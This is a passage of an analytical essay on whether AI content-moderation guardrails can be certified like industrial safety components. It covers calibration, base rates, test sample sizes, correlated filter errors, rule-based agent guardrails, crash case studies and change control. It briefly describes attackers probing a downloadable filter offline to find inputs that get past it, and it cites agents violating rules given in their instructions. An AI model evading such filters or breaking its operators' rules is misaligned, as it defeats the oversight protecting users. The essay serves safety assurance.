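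Li and colleagues built their own guardrail, LPG, to name the rule behind each verdict. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audited LPG and other detectors in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* LPG cited the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when they replaced that clause with one that allowed the behavior. So a correct citation doesn't show that the rule affected the verdict. In their tests, step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem but was slower.

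Sadhu and colleagues also found that a simple program could separate violations from permitted texts almost perfectly on DynaBench by looking only at which words each text contained, without seeing the policy. A good DynaBench score is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail follows custom rules.

Rewriting the tutor company's violence policy to allow history lessons might therefore accomplish very little. To check, the company could collect 50 lesson texts about wars that the old policy forbids and the new one permits, run them under both policies, and count how many verdicts change. The test takes an afternoon and needs no messages from children. A supplier could run similar tests for the reference policies and publish the results.

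### Scores and thresholds

Many products act on a guardrail's score rather than a plain yes or no. They might block anything above 0.95, allow anything below 0.05 and send the rest to a person. This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that verdicts with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Researchers measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps.

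For the small Qwen3Guard model, Pham and colleagues found calibration errors of 2 to 9 points on familiar kinds of text and 40 to 49 points on agent records and outside policies. Every open guardrail they tested had an error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar set. With an error of 49 points, a filter could be 95% confident on average and right less than half the time. The three-way arrangement would then send few of the filter's mistakes to a person, because its confidence in them would be high.

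A badly placed threshold is much easier to fix. Sadhu and colleagues tested several guardrails on written cases from 20 areas of regulation, a task most of the guardrails weren't designed for. With the original thresholds, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.158 and WildGuard 0.124. Both still ranked the cases well. Qwen3Guard scored a random violation higher than a random permitted case about 91% of the time, and WildGuard did so about 88% of the time. When the team reset the thresholds using a budget of ten labelled pairs, Qwen3Guard's F1 rose to 0.804 and WildGuard's to 0.715. Llama Guard 3 ranked the cases less well, and its F1 rose only from 0.265 to 0.580.

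This is probably the most encouraging result for certification in these experiments, because it suggests that a supplier could certify how well its filter ranks texts under stated conditions and let the integrator set the threshold. But ten pairs are only enough to set the threshold roughly, and no threshold helps if the filter no longer ranks texts well.

Local retraining can repair more. Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 existing safety cases as conversations and agent records, then retrained the small Qwen3Guard on these together with the original messages and answers. Its F1 on ATBench rose from 0.10 to 0.66, its calibration error fell below 10 points on all three unfamiliar sets, and its average F1 on the familiar sets hardly changed. They don't claim that the retrained model would handle entirely new kinds of harm or tools.

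However, a retrained model is a new component, so the supplier's certificate would no longer cover it, just as an FAA acceptance letter doesn't cover altered software. The certificate can still cover an adjustable threshold if the manual includes instructions for choosing it.

### Rare harm and common harm

Suppose the supplier's figures from the earlier example of two integrators, a 10% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate, hold exactly in two products that each receive 100,000 messages a month. In one product, perhaps an anonymous chat service, 5% of the messages are harmful, compared with 0.1% in the other, a homework app.

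| | Chat service | Homework app |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 1,998 |
| Missed harmful messages | 500 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 70% | 4% |

The homework app's moderators have to read about 23 flags to find one real problem, and will probably stop paying attention to them. If the app blocks flagged messages automatically, it blocks about 22 harmless messages for every harmful one. For 70% of flags to be correct, the guardrail's false alarm rate would have to be about 0.04%, a fiftieth of the supplier's figure.

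F1 also changes even when the filter stays the same. With these error rates, it would be 0.94 on a benchmark where half the inputs are harmful, 0.79 in the chat service and 0.08 in the homework app. Suppliers should therefore publish miss and false alarm rates, because a buyer can calculate what to expect from those but not from F1 alone.

The same problem affects scores. Suppose that 90% of the items scoring 0.9 on a half-harmful test set were harmful. That score is then nine times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. The chat service has 1 harmful message for every 19 harmless ones, so among messages scoring 0.9 the ratio is 9 to 19, and about 32% are harmful. In the homework app the ratio is 9 to 999, and less than 1% are harmful. A score of 0.9 therefore matches the probability of harm on the test set but greatly overestimates it in both products.

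IEC's proven-in-use rule about matching input frequencies addresses the same problem. A guardrail's manual could be less strict than that rule, because an integrator that knows what share of its messages are harmful can adjust the test results for that share.

### Conditions a buyer could measure, and the size of a local test

A supplier's results can hold in a new product, but only if several conditions hold that today's documents rarely state. Most of them are easy enough to write down and check. A manual for a moderation model could include the following, with limits that are only illustrative:

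| Condition | How the integrator checks it |
|---|---|
| The policy is one of the supplier's reference policies, word for word | Compare the two files |
| Removing or reversing a custom rule changes the verdict on at least 90% of texts that depend on it | Run the same texts under both policies |
| Every text is in a language with its own published error rates | Run a language detector on a sample |
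| The guardrail receives at most 500 words at a time | Count the words in each call |
| It receives chat messages, without attached documents or records of agent actions | Trace what the software sends |
| Between 1% and 10% of messages are disallowed | Label a random sample of 1,000 |
| The threshold comes from examples labelled in this product | Keep the examples and repeat the calculation |

The conditions don't require the product's texts to be similar enough to the supplier's test texts. This requirement is important, but nobody can yet measure that similarity well. "Written by adults" is only a rough substitute. A change of domain that looks large to a person barely affected PolicyGuard-4B's results, while a few harmless paragraphs disrupted Llama Guard 4's. Only a test on the product's own messages can show how much a difference affects a guardrail's results.

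A tester needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² items to estimate an error rate p to within ±d with 95% confidence. Estimating a miss rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 385 disallowed messages, and estimating a false alarm rate near 2% to within half a point takes about 3,000 allowed ones.

An integrator might need only a pass-or-fail result. The tutor company could collect 400 disallowed messages and accept Sieve if it misses no more than 29. A filter with a true miss rate of 10% would pass less than 5% of the time, while one with Sieve's promised rate of 6% would pass almost 90% of the time. If the company wants separate results for nine-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds, it needs 400 messages from each group.

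Most integrators can easily collect 3,000 allowed messages, so they can measure false alarms themselves within days of a trial launch. Finding 400 disallowed messages is much harder. Someone reading messages at random would have to go through about 8,000 in the chat service, but about 400,000 in the homework app. At ten seconds per message, that is 22 hours of reading for the chat service and more than 1,100 for the homework app.

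There are shortcuts, but each has a bias. Reading only the messages that score above a low threshold finds the near misses but not the harmful messages that the filter scored as harmless. Staff can write examples, but their messages won't sound like those of thirteen-year-olds. A shared test set from several tutoring companies would be better, if the companies could agree on how to protect the children's privacy.

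An independent assessor would therefore be most useful for measuring miss rates, separately for each language, age group and format the supplier wants to sell the guardrail for. Integrators can measure false alarms and set thresholds themselves, and they have to, because no supplier knows what ordinary messages look like in each customer's product.

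## Whether a learned filter can be given an integrity level

An assessor who measures Sieve's miss rate for each language, age group and format will give the buyer a page of percentages. Many buyers would prefer a single grade, like the SIL on a gas sensor's certificate. Engineers disagree about whether a trained model can have an integrity level at all. Even if it can, Sieve's supplier would be wrong to advertise it as SIL 1 because it misses 6% of disallowed texts under its stated conditions, although that rate is within the numerical range for SIL 1.

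### What the SIL figures measure

For safety functions that a plant rarely needs, IEC 61508 defines each integrity level by the probability that the function fails when needed. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below. The last column shows how many trials in a row must succeed before a tester can be 95% confident that that probability is below the level's upper limit.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Trials needed without a failure |
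|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 up to 0.1 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 up to 0.01 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 up to 0.001 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 up to 0.0001 | 29,956 |

The probability applies to the whole safety function, so failures elsewhere in the product count too. Suppose the tutor company's call to Sieve times out and lets the text through 2% of the time, and a bug makes the app ignore 3% of flags. The function works on 0.94 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 89.4% of disallowed texts and fails on 10.6%, which is outside SIL 1.

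These bands also apply only to functions used no more than once a year. A homework app that receives 100 disallowed messages a month needs its filter several times a day. For functions used more than once a year, IEC 61508 instead limits dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The app would receive about 13,700 disallowed messages in that time. If every miss counts as a dangerous failure, the filter needs a miss rate below about 0.007%, roughly 800 times lower than Sieve's.

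These probabilities, however, are for random hardware failures. A worn relay that fails on 1 demand in 50 will probably work at the next attempt, whereas Sieve will normally miss the same misspelled threat every time. Repeatable misses are design faults, so a learned filter would need a systematic capability grade, which is based on how it was developed.

### Why the usual rigor fits a trained model badly

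ISO 26262 requires evidence about each software component, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains. That evidence starts from a written specification, which a trained model mostly lacks.

The main international text on the problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that training data replace the specification, so engineers have no individual statements to trace through the design. Šljivo and colleagues could write "stop within 0.04 radians" and test for it, whereas Sieve's supplier can write "flag threats", but the details are spread over perhaps 100,000 labelled texts. If the labellers disagreed about sarcastic threats, the model learned an undocumented mixture of their opinions.

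The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on the model treating an unfamiliar input much like the familiar inputs most similar to it, which some learning methods do badly.

Repairs are also hard to check. A programmer who fixes an ordinary fault changes a few lines, and a reviewer can see which other functions use them. If Sieve's supplier adds 5,000 texts of teenage slang to the training data to reduce misses, the retrained model may start flagging song lyrics, and nobody can predict this by reading the new texts. TR 5469 warns that adding training data to reduce one risk can weaken protection against another.

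Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, which IEC 61508 expects at higher integrity levels, is almost meaningless for a learned filter. A neural network performs nearly the same arithmetic on every text, so the single message "hello" may exercise almost all of its code. High coverage would therefore not show whether the filter detects threats.

But a guardrail also contains ordinary software. Programmers can specify, review and test the code that loads the model, divides long texts and returns "no verdict" after a timeout. A supplier could reasonably claim a systematic capability for that code. The claim would be useful because a mistake in the code can let every unchecked message through, but a buyer may mistakenly think it also covers the model's verdicts.

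The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, concludes that developers will have to fill the gap with other kinds of safety argument. It also says the field has no generally agreed norms of good practice for AI. An assessor asked to grade Sieve's development would therefore have to decide what counts as careful work while judging whether the supplier had done it.

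### What 300 trials without a miss can show

Testing is the obvious alternative. If a filter's true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. With a miss rate of 1% and 299 trials, this is 0.99^299, or about 5%. A tester who sees no misses in about 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

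A filter must be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. Sieve's 6% is below 10%, but it would pass the 29-trial test only about one time in six and practically never pass the 299-trial test. A tester can allow for some misses by running more trials. For example, at most one miss in 473 trials also supports a rate below 1%. At 10 disallowed messages a month, the small homework app would need two and a half years to collect 299, and about 25 years to collect 2,995.

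The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of threats in standard English and 40% of threats in teenage slang. If the test contains no slang, the filter has about a 74% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. In a product where a tenth of the threats are in slang, its miss rate is about 4%, four times the limit the test seemed to support. Similarly, 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 threats are much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate threats.

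TR 5469 accepts statistical claims of this kind for a specific application under specified conditions, but says that they give no hard upper limit on errors. It also suggests including more of the rare, serious cases in the test than occur in practice. This is sensible for a guardrail as long as the supplier reports those cases separately, because the overall miss rate depends on how many the tester chose to add.

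The calculation fails when people choose their messages to defeat the filter. If each new attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 299 attempts has a 95% chance of finding one that works. They can then reuse it and post it online. With a downloadable model, they can make these attempts on their own computer, where the supplier will never see them. TR 5469 adds that inputs crafted to fool one model often fool models with a different design.

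This makes the statistics much more useful for some categories than for others. Children who write about hurting themselves mostly aren't trying to get past a filter, so a good sample of their messages can support a claim about future ones. People asking for help with a cyberattack may try dozens of wordings, so a failure probability would mislead the buyer. For that category, a supplier should instead report how long skilled testers took to beat the filter.

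### Two filters that each miss 10%

An integrator that finds one filter too weak may add a second and block any text that either flags. The share of disallowed texts that gets past both is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the texts the first missed.

If each filter misses 10% and their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. If the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%. In the worst case, both miss the same texts, and the second filter adds only false alarms.

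Filters are unlikely to fail independently even when separate people build them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program to the same specification, then ran the programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. The likely reason is that some inputs are difficult for everybody, which applies to filters as well as to the ordinary programs in the study.

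*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 language models, found the same tendency in AI. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That figure can't be used in the calculation above because it doesn't include how often both models were wrong. The study also found that larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Integrators who buy the two best filters on the market should therefore not assume 1%.

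Carmakers face this question whenever they split a safety requirement between two parts so that each can have a lower ASIL than the original requirement. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) notes that the split depends on the parts being independent and diverse. To make learned parts more diverse, TR 5469 suggests using different teams, labelling rules and training data. But it cites research in which diverse models still weren't robust enough against deliberate attacks, and it says developers who rely on redundancy should demonstrate that the parts don't fail together.

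A guardrail supplier can't demonstrate this in advance because it doesn't know which other filter the integrator will use. The integrator can test the pair, but only the texts that the first filter misses show how much the second one adds. A test with 400 disallowed messages would yield about 40 such texts. If the second filter also missed half of them, the integrator could estimate that overlap to within about 15 percentage points. The pair's miss rate could then be anywhere from about 3.5% to 6.5%, an estimate precise enough to reject the 1% expected if the filters' misses were independent.

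### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

TR 5469 doesn't assign SILs to learned components. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well engineers can assess it:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough.
- **Class II:** existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a suitable set of methods.

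Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III, while the software libraries they run on can be in Class I. A model simple enough for people to understand and verify can also be in Class I, even if it learned its parameters from data.

A separate scale describes how the product uses the technology. If Sieve blocks messages automatically as part of a safety function, it is probably at usage level A1. If it supplies diagnostic information but makes no automatic decision, it is at A2. Level C covers technology outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, including an extra layer of protection whose failure wouldn't make the risk unacceptable. Level D covers technology that is separated enough that it can't affect the safety function. The same version of Sieve can therefore be at A1 in one product and C in another.

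Under this scheme, engineers can assess some of a component's properties without the system it will run in, but they can't complete the assessment because the usage level depends on the product. A supplier could assume a level and write it in the safety manual. For a deep model, "assumed usage level C" would be much less misleading than "SIL 1". The integrator would learn from it that the product needs another protection that is sufficient without the filter.

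TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and TR 5469 reports that this advice is under review.

A three-part successor, TS 22440, will add requirements. According to BSI, experts in AI and functional safety are drafting it together. According to DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, the first part is for use with the functional safety standards that already apply, so a supplier would probably look to IEC 61508 for the rules on selling a separate component, including the safety manual. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

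### A stop-sign detector under the car industry's AI rules

The car industry has a more detailed text, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024). It adapts ISO 26262 to learned components and covers AI used as a safety mechanism, the role closest to a guardrail's. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how a learned part gets its requirements, with the example of a camera system that recognizes stop signs:

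1. The vehicle's engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable.
2. They estimate how many signs the car will pass in that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.
3. They work out how many video frames must show the sign for the car to react, and how far away it must start braking at its top speed on a bad road.
4. They require the detector to find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and to place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

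It is acceptable for the detector to miss 1 frame in 20 because each sign appears in many frames. If misses were independent, it would miss five frames in a row about once in 3 million attempts. But a branch in front of the sign could easily hide it in all five, so the vehicle's engineers can't rely on that figure. A guardrail often checks each message only once, so a 5% miss rate means it misses 5% of the messages it should catch.

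The developers must also report the detector's known weaknesses, and the conditions that trigger them, to the team responsible for the rest of the vehicle. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies the same rules to a model that estimates a battery's charge, describes repeated feedback between work on the model and work on the surrounding system. A supplier with no customer has nobody to send this feedback to.

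ISO describes the resulting safety argument as specific to a project. A supplier without a vehicle could presumably assume the 95% and the 80 metres, as it would for any safety element out of context. The carmaker would then have to check those figures against its vehicle's speeds and brakes, and still write its own safety argument. The rules may also change. ISO marks the 2024 text as due for revision, and in February 2026 it registered proposals for a first part on definitions and a second on general requirements.

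### Aviation and the National Academies

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024. Under its guidance, an applicant defines the conditions in which the learned part will operate, then controls its data, training and testing through a process called learning assurance. EASA expected to limit the use of learned parts at the two most critical software levels, A and B, until the industry had more experience. The paper allows for detailed evidence about the learned part, but the applicant submits it as part of a real system, in line with aviation's general rule.

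*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), by a team from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a camera system that reads airport signs. The team had earlier designed a version for Level D, the second-least critical level. To reach Level C, they used two neural networks of different designs and compared their outputs. The system is a research example that no regulator has approved, and its design relies on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. Level C applies to the pair, so a supplier selling only one of the networks couldn't claim it.

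The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because training methods sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones. They want developers to divide the product's operating conditions into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each and verify each scenario separately. An independent team should collect the test data. For a homework tutor, one scenario might be a threat of self-harm expressed in slang, which would have a much lower permitted miss rate than swearing.

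An outside laboratory could measure a filter's errors in each scenario without having the product. But only the integrator can set the accuracy targets, because they depend partly on how easily the rest of the product can deal with mistakes. The National Academies also find that some assumptions behind a learned component can't be checked before people use it, such as whether the training data varied in all the ways that new situations will. An integrator can't confirm such an assumption even from a supplier's carefully worded safety manual.

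### Rules that engineers can check exactly

Some developers put a simpler checker around the learned part. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a hard-to-verify AI component with a monitor that engineers generate from formal rules. The monitor detects failures and puts the car into a safe state. The paper suggests that a monitor verified to ASIL B could support an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function. That seems optimistic, because if engineers split an ASIL D requirement under ISO 26262, a part at ASIL B needs an independent partner that also reaches ASIL B, and there is no accepted way to show that the AI component does.

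A moderation model also has the disadvantage of being the checker, so if engineers can't verify it either, they have added a second uncertain part. Rule-based guardrails avoid this problem.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies such guardrails for AI agents. In one example, an airline agent can cancel tickets, but a short program first checks that the customer's identity matches the name on the ticket. An engineer can read the program and show, without a test sample, that no mismatched request will pass, whatever the customer types and however many times they try.

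The team collected the safety and security requirements for three agents: an airline assistant, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. They judged that ordinary programs could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. Simple checks, such as comparing two values or asking the user to confirm, were enough for 88 of those 93.

They then ran the agents with the requirements only in their instructions, and again with the guardrails:

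| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, instructions only | Tasks completed, instructions only | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the guardrails, no task contained a violation of an enforced rule. The program rejects any action that breaks one, so this result follows from the design and isn't a measured error rate. More surprisingly, the agents also completed more tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a rejected agent reads the error message and tries a permitted action instead. The improvements for the airline agent could be due to chance, but those for the other two are statistically significant.

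Newer models would probably break fewer rules than GPT-5 did, but they still wouldn't guarantee compliance. A company that can block a damaging action with one line of code has little reason to rely on the model to avoid it.

The study has several limits. The team used language models to write the medical requirements, while the other two sets came from existing benchmarks. The team also left out of the experiment ten medical requirements it had classed as enforceable, because they needed expert knowledge it didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Language models also played the users. All three agents had a narrow job and a fixed set of tools, and the team expects that listing the rules for a general-purpose assistant would be much harder.

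They also found four kinds of requirement that rules couldn't enforce:

- using a particular tone or style
- never inventing information
- following a procedure in the right order throughout a conversation
- applying common sense, for instance in deciding whether a customer has really asked for compensation.

Engineers can sometimes replace a vague requirement with a precise one. For example, they could block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". A program can enforce this rule perfectly, but the rule would exclude a customer who writes "I want my money back". The profanity filter that blocked the name "Scunthorpe" also applied an exact rule that didn't capture what people meant.

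Rule-based guardrails therefore suit the older integrity levels much better than moderation models do, because a reviewer can trace each rule from a requirement to a few lines of code. But they are harder to sell as finished components. The airline's rule needs the airline's ticket database, and another company would have to write its own rule. A supplier could certify the engine that runs the rules, guaranteeing that no action goes ahead until it has passed every applicable rule. The integrator would have to write correct rules, keep the data accurate and make sure every action goes through the engine.

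Hong and colleagues recommend learned guardrails for important requirements that rules can't enforce. The process industry offers a precedent for how much to rely on them. Under IEC 61511, its version of IEC 61508, engineers may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from an ordinary control system that wasn't built to the safety standard. A learned filter could get the same credit if tests in the actual product support a miss rate below 10%. The airline could then use verified rules for cancellations and a learned filter to catch invented information, while planning for up to one in ten invented answers to reach a customer.

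## Whether product makers would do their share, and what updates break

The airline can plan for one invented answer in ten only if it has tested the filter in its own product. Every way of handling reusable safety parts requires similar work from the product maker, who has to read the supplier's documents, check that the part fits and report problems. If most product makers skip this work, even an excellent safety manual protects almost nobody.

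Some engineers in established industries think that many product makers skip their share of the safety work. Intertek (2026), a testing company, describes compliance with safety manuals as "essential but often neglected in practice". It also blames violated assumptions, rather than technical failures, for most problems with integrating car parts developed out of context. Intertek gives no figures and sells help with this problem, so its remarks are only informed opinion.

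US investigators' accounts of two fatal road crashes are more detailed. They show that an integrator can know about a part's limits and still leave people unprotected, though two crashes are too few to establish how common such neglect is.

### A car that couldn't brake for crossing traffic

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was on a highway near Williston, Florida, with its Autopilot system controlling the speed and steering. A truck turned left across its path, and the car hit the trailer at 74 mph, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's automatic emergency braking was switched on but didn't activate. Its designers hadn't built it to recognise crossing vehicles.

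Mobileye, an Israeli company, supplied the chip that processed the camera's images. The chip identified vehicles using a large collection of pictures of their rear ends, according to the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2017). After the crash, Mobileye said in a statement published by the news site Electrek that emergency braking at the time was designed only for rear-end collisions. Tesla replied that it had designed Autopilot itself, using components from inside and outside the company.

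The statement doesn't show what Mobileye had told Tesla before the crash, but the limit was already known. An NHTSA-sponsored research project had reported in 2011 that such systems couldn't respond reliably to crossing traffic. NHTSA also asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers, and none said that its braking systems up to the 2016 models were designed to respond to crossing traffic. NHTSA found no defect in the Tesla.

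Tesla's owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering was intended for fully attentive drivers on roads that vehicles can enter and leave only by ramps, where trucks don't turn across traffic. This advice was part of a ten-page section with 16 warnings and 4 cautions. The car could determine the type of road from satellite positioning and map data, and it limited its speed on some roads, but Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. On the driver's last trip, Autopilot was active for 37 of the 41 minutes and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

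Tesla passed on a condition of use, as a rail company does, but to a driver who could ignore it. The NTSB recommended that carmakers build in safeguards that limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify those safeguards.

A supplier can stop selling to a customer whose use of its product worries it. Mobileye's chairman said the company had broken with Tesla because Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety", according to Fortune's *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016). Tesla called this account inaccurate and said the real cause was its own plan to develop a vision system. The maker of a downloadable guardrail can't cut off a customer this way, because its customers already have the file.

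### A braking system that was off

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

Volvo had made this arrangement possible, and the NTSB reports that the two companies had technical reasons for it. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret signals. The brake module also could not choose between commands from Volvo's system and Uber's.

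Uber didn't fully replace the protection it had switched off. Its system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of worries about false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to take over, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

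Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results may somewhat overstate how well the braking would have worked, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed for Volvo's pedestrian protection. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety without replacing its full capabilities. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available during automated driving, so the conflict could be solved.

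A better manual would probably have made little difference in Tempe, since both companies already understood the conflict. Uber's testing division had no dedicated safety manager to ask what would protect a pedestrian once Volvo's braking was off. A company that disables a cloud provider's default filter because it clashes with its own should likewise ask what will protect its users once the default filter is off.

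### How AI companies choose and configure guardrails

The public evidence on AI products is patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 prominent agents, using information that was public at the end of 2025. It found no documented guardrails for 9 of them, no internal safety results for 25 and no information on outside testing for 23. Some of these products may have protections that aren't publicly documented, and some companies may tell paying customers more. But anyone relying on public documents would struggle to check a guardrail's assumptions against most of these products.

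Companies that sell tools for building agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules and leave the setup to customers. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, uses Purple Llama, Meta's collection of safety tools. An outside firm has tested Breeze's security, but the researchers found no published methods or results. By default, Breeze asks for approval before an agent acts, but customers can change this setting, and agents that start automatically can run without approval.

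These settings can matter more than the choice of guardrail. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) gives results for one production guardrail in five configurations, each tested on 2,000 messages from users and agents. An allowlist normally describes what a product permits, and a blocklist describes what it forbids.

| Configuration | Disallowed messages missed, out of 996 | Allowed messages blocked, out of 1,004 |
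|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 249 (25%) | 37 (3.7%) |
| With allowlist | 99 (9.9%) | 37 (3.7%) |
| Iterated | 47 (4.7%) | 36 (3.6%) |
| Blocklist | 488 (49%) | 87 (8.7%) |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 20 (2.0%) | 82 (8.2%) |

The worst configuration missed 24 times as many disallowed messages as the best. The blocklist did worse than the baseline on both measures, although it sounds like a cautious choice. Some of the test messages were synthetic, so the rates may differ in real use. Even so, a buyer would learn very little from a certificate that named this guardrail without its configuration.

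Product makers also vary in how well they understand their tools. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies, mostly about fairness, explanations of model decisions, and documentation. More than 120 of them found that even people assigned to such work often lacked expertise or training. In one study, many participants ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding which ones were appropriate. In finance, healthcare and hiring, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. If the law required product makers to check a guardrail, they could easily end up completing the paperwork without having anyone qualified to do the check.

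Encouragingly, studies since 2023 also describe companies that test routinely, adapt checklists to their own work and record failures reported by users. Some managers now judge employees partly on the quality of their documentation. Companies still struggle to keep documents up to date when models change quickly, and it's often unclear whose job this is.

Most of these studies relied on interviews. Only three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what practitioners report than of what they do. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) says that researchers know little about the daily work of teams building on language models. In the related field of AI-written software, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) counted 272 mentions of safeguards in the literature, of which 149 were only recommendations,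 85 were descriptions of use and 38 were evaluations. Good figures on how many companies keep a guardrail's default settings are also hard to find.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They say the conversations continued anyway. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. If the allegations are right, the detector worked but the product didn't respond adequately, even though one company made both.

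### Six changes and who can notice them

A product maker that does everything properly before launch still has to deal with changes afterwards. Engineers handle these through change control, which means that before anyone changes a part, someone works out which earlier claims the change affects and which tests to repeat. With a guardrail, the company that needs to repeat the tests may not know that anything has changed.

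| Change | Who can notice it | What it may void |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model | The integrator, from the version number or the file's hash | The measured error rates and the integrator's threshold |
| The integrator moves the threshold | The integrator, but usually not the supplier | The published miss and false alarm rates |
| The integrator revises the content policy | The integrator, and the supplier if it hosts the policy | Any claim about a reference policy |
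| The supplier silently updates a hosted service | The supplier, or an integrator that keeps repeating a fixed test | The integrator's acceptance test |
| Someone fine-tunes a copy of an open model | Anyone who compares the copy's hash with the original's | Every claim about the original's verdicts |
| The product gets a new main model | The integrator, unless a platform chooses the model, but not the guardrail's supplier | Assumptions about the length, format and style of answers, and about shared weaknesses |

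Retraining can cause trouble even if the new model is better. Suppose the tutor company blocks texts that score above 0.80. Sieve 2.1 scores one threat at 0.83, and Sieve 2.2 scores it at 0.76. The new version may rank threats above harmless texts just as reliably, but the app now lets that threat through. OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that customers may need to recalibrate rules based on its scores as it upgrades the model.

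The change in the last row is easy to overlook because the guardrail itself stays the same. If the tutor's old chat model wrote answers of about 150 words and its replacement writes 900, the new answers exceed a 500-word limit in the guardrail's manual. The new model may also make mistakes that the guardrail is bad at detecting. Nine of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* let users choose between models from different providers, so a customer may be able to cause this problem by switching models.

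To catch a silent update, an integrator can send the same texts to the service every night and compare the verdicts. If an update changes the verdict on 2% of similar texts, a set of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that changes. Comparing scores is more sensitive, because an update may shift nearly all of them slightly. The integrator has to allow for small variations, though, because some hosted models produce them even without an update.

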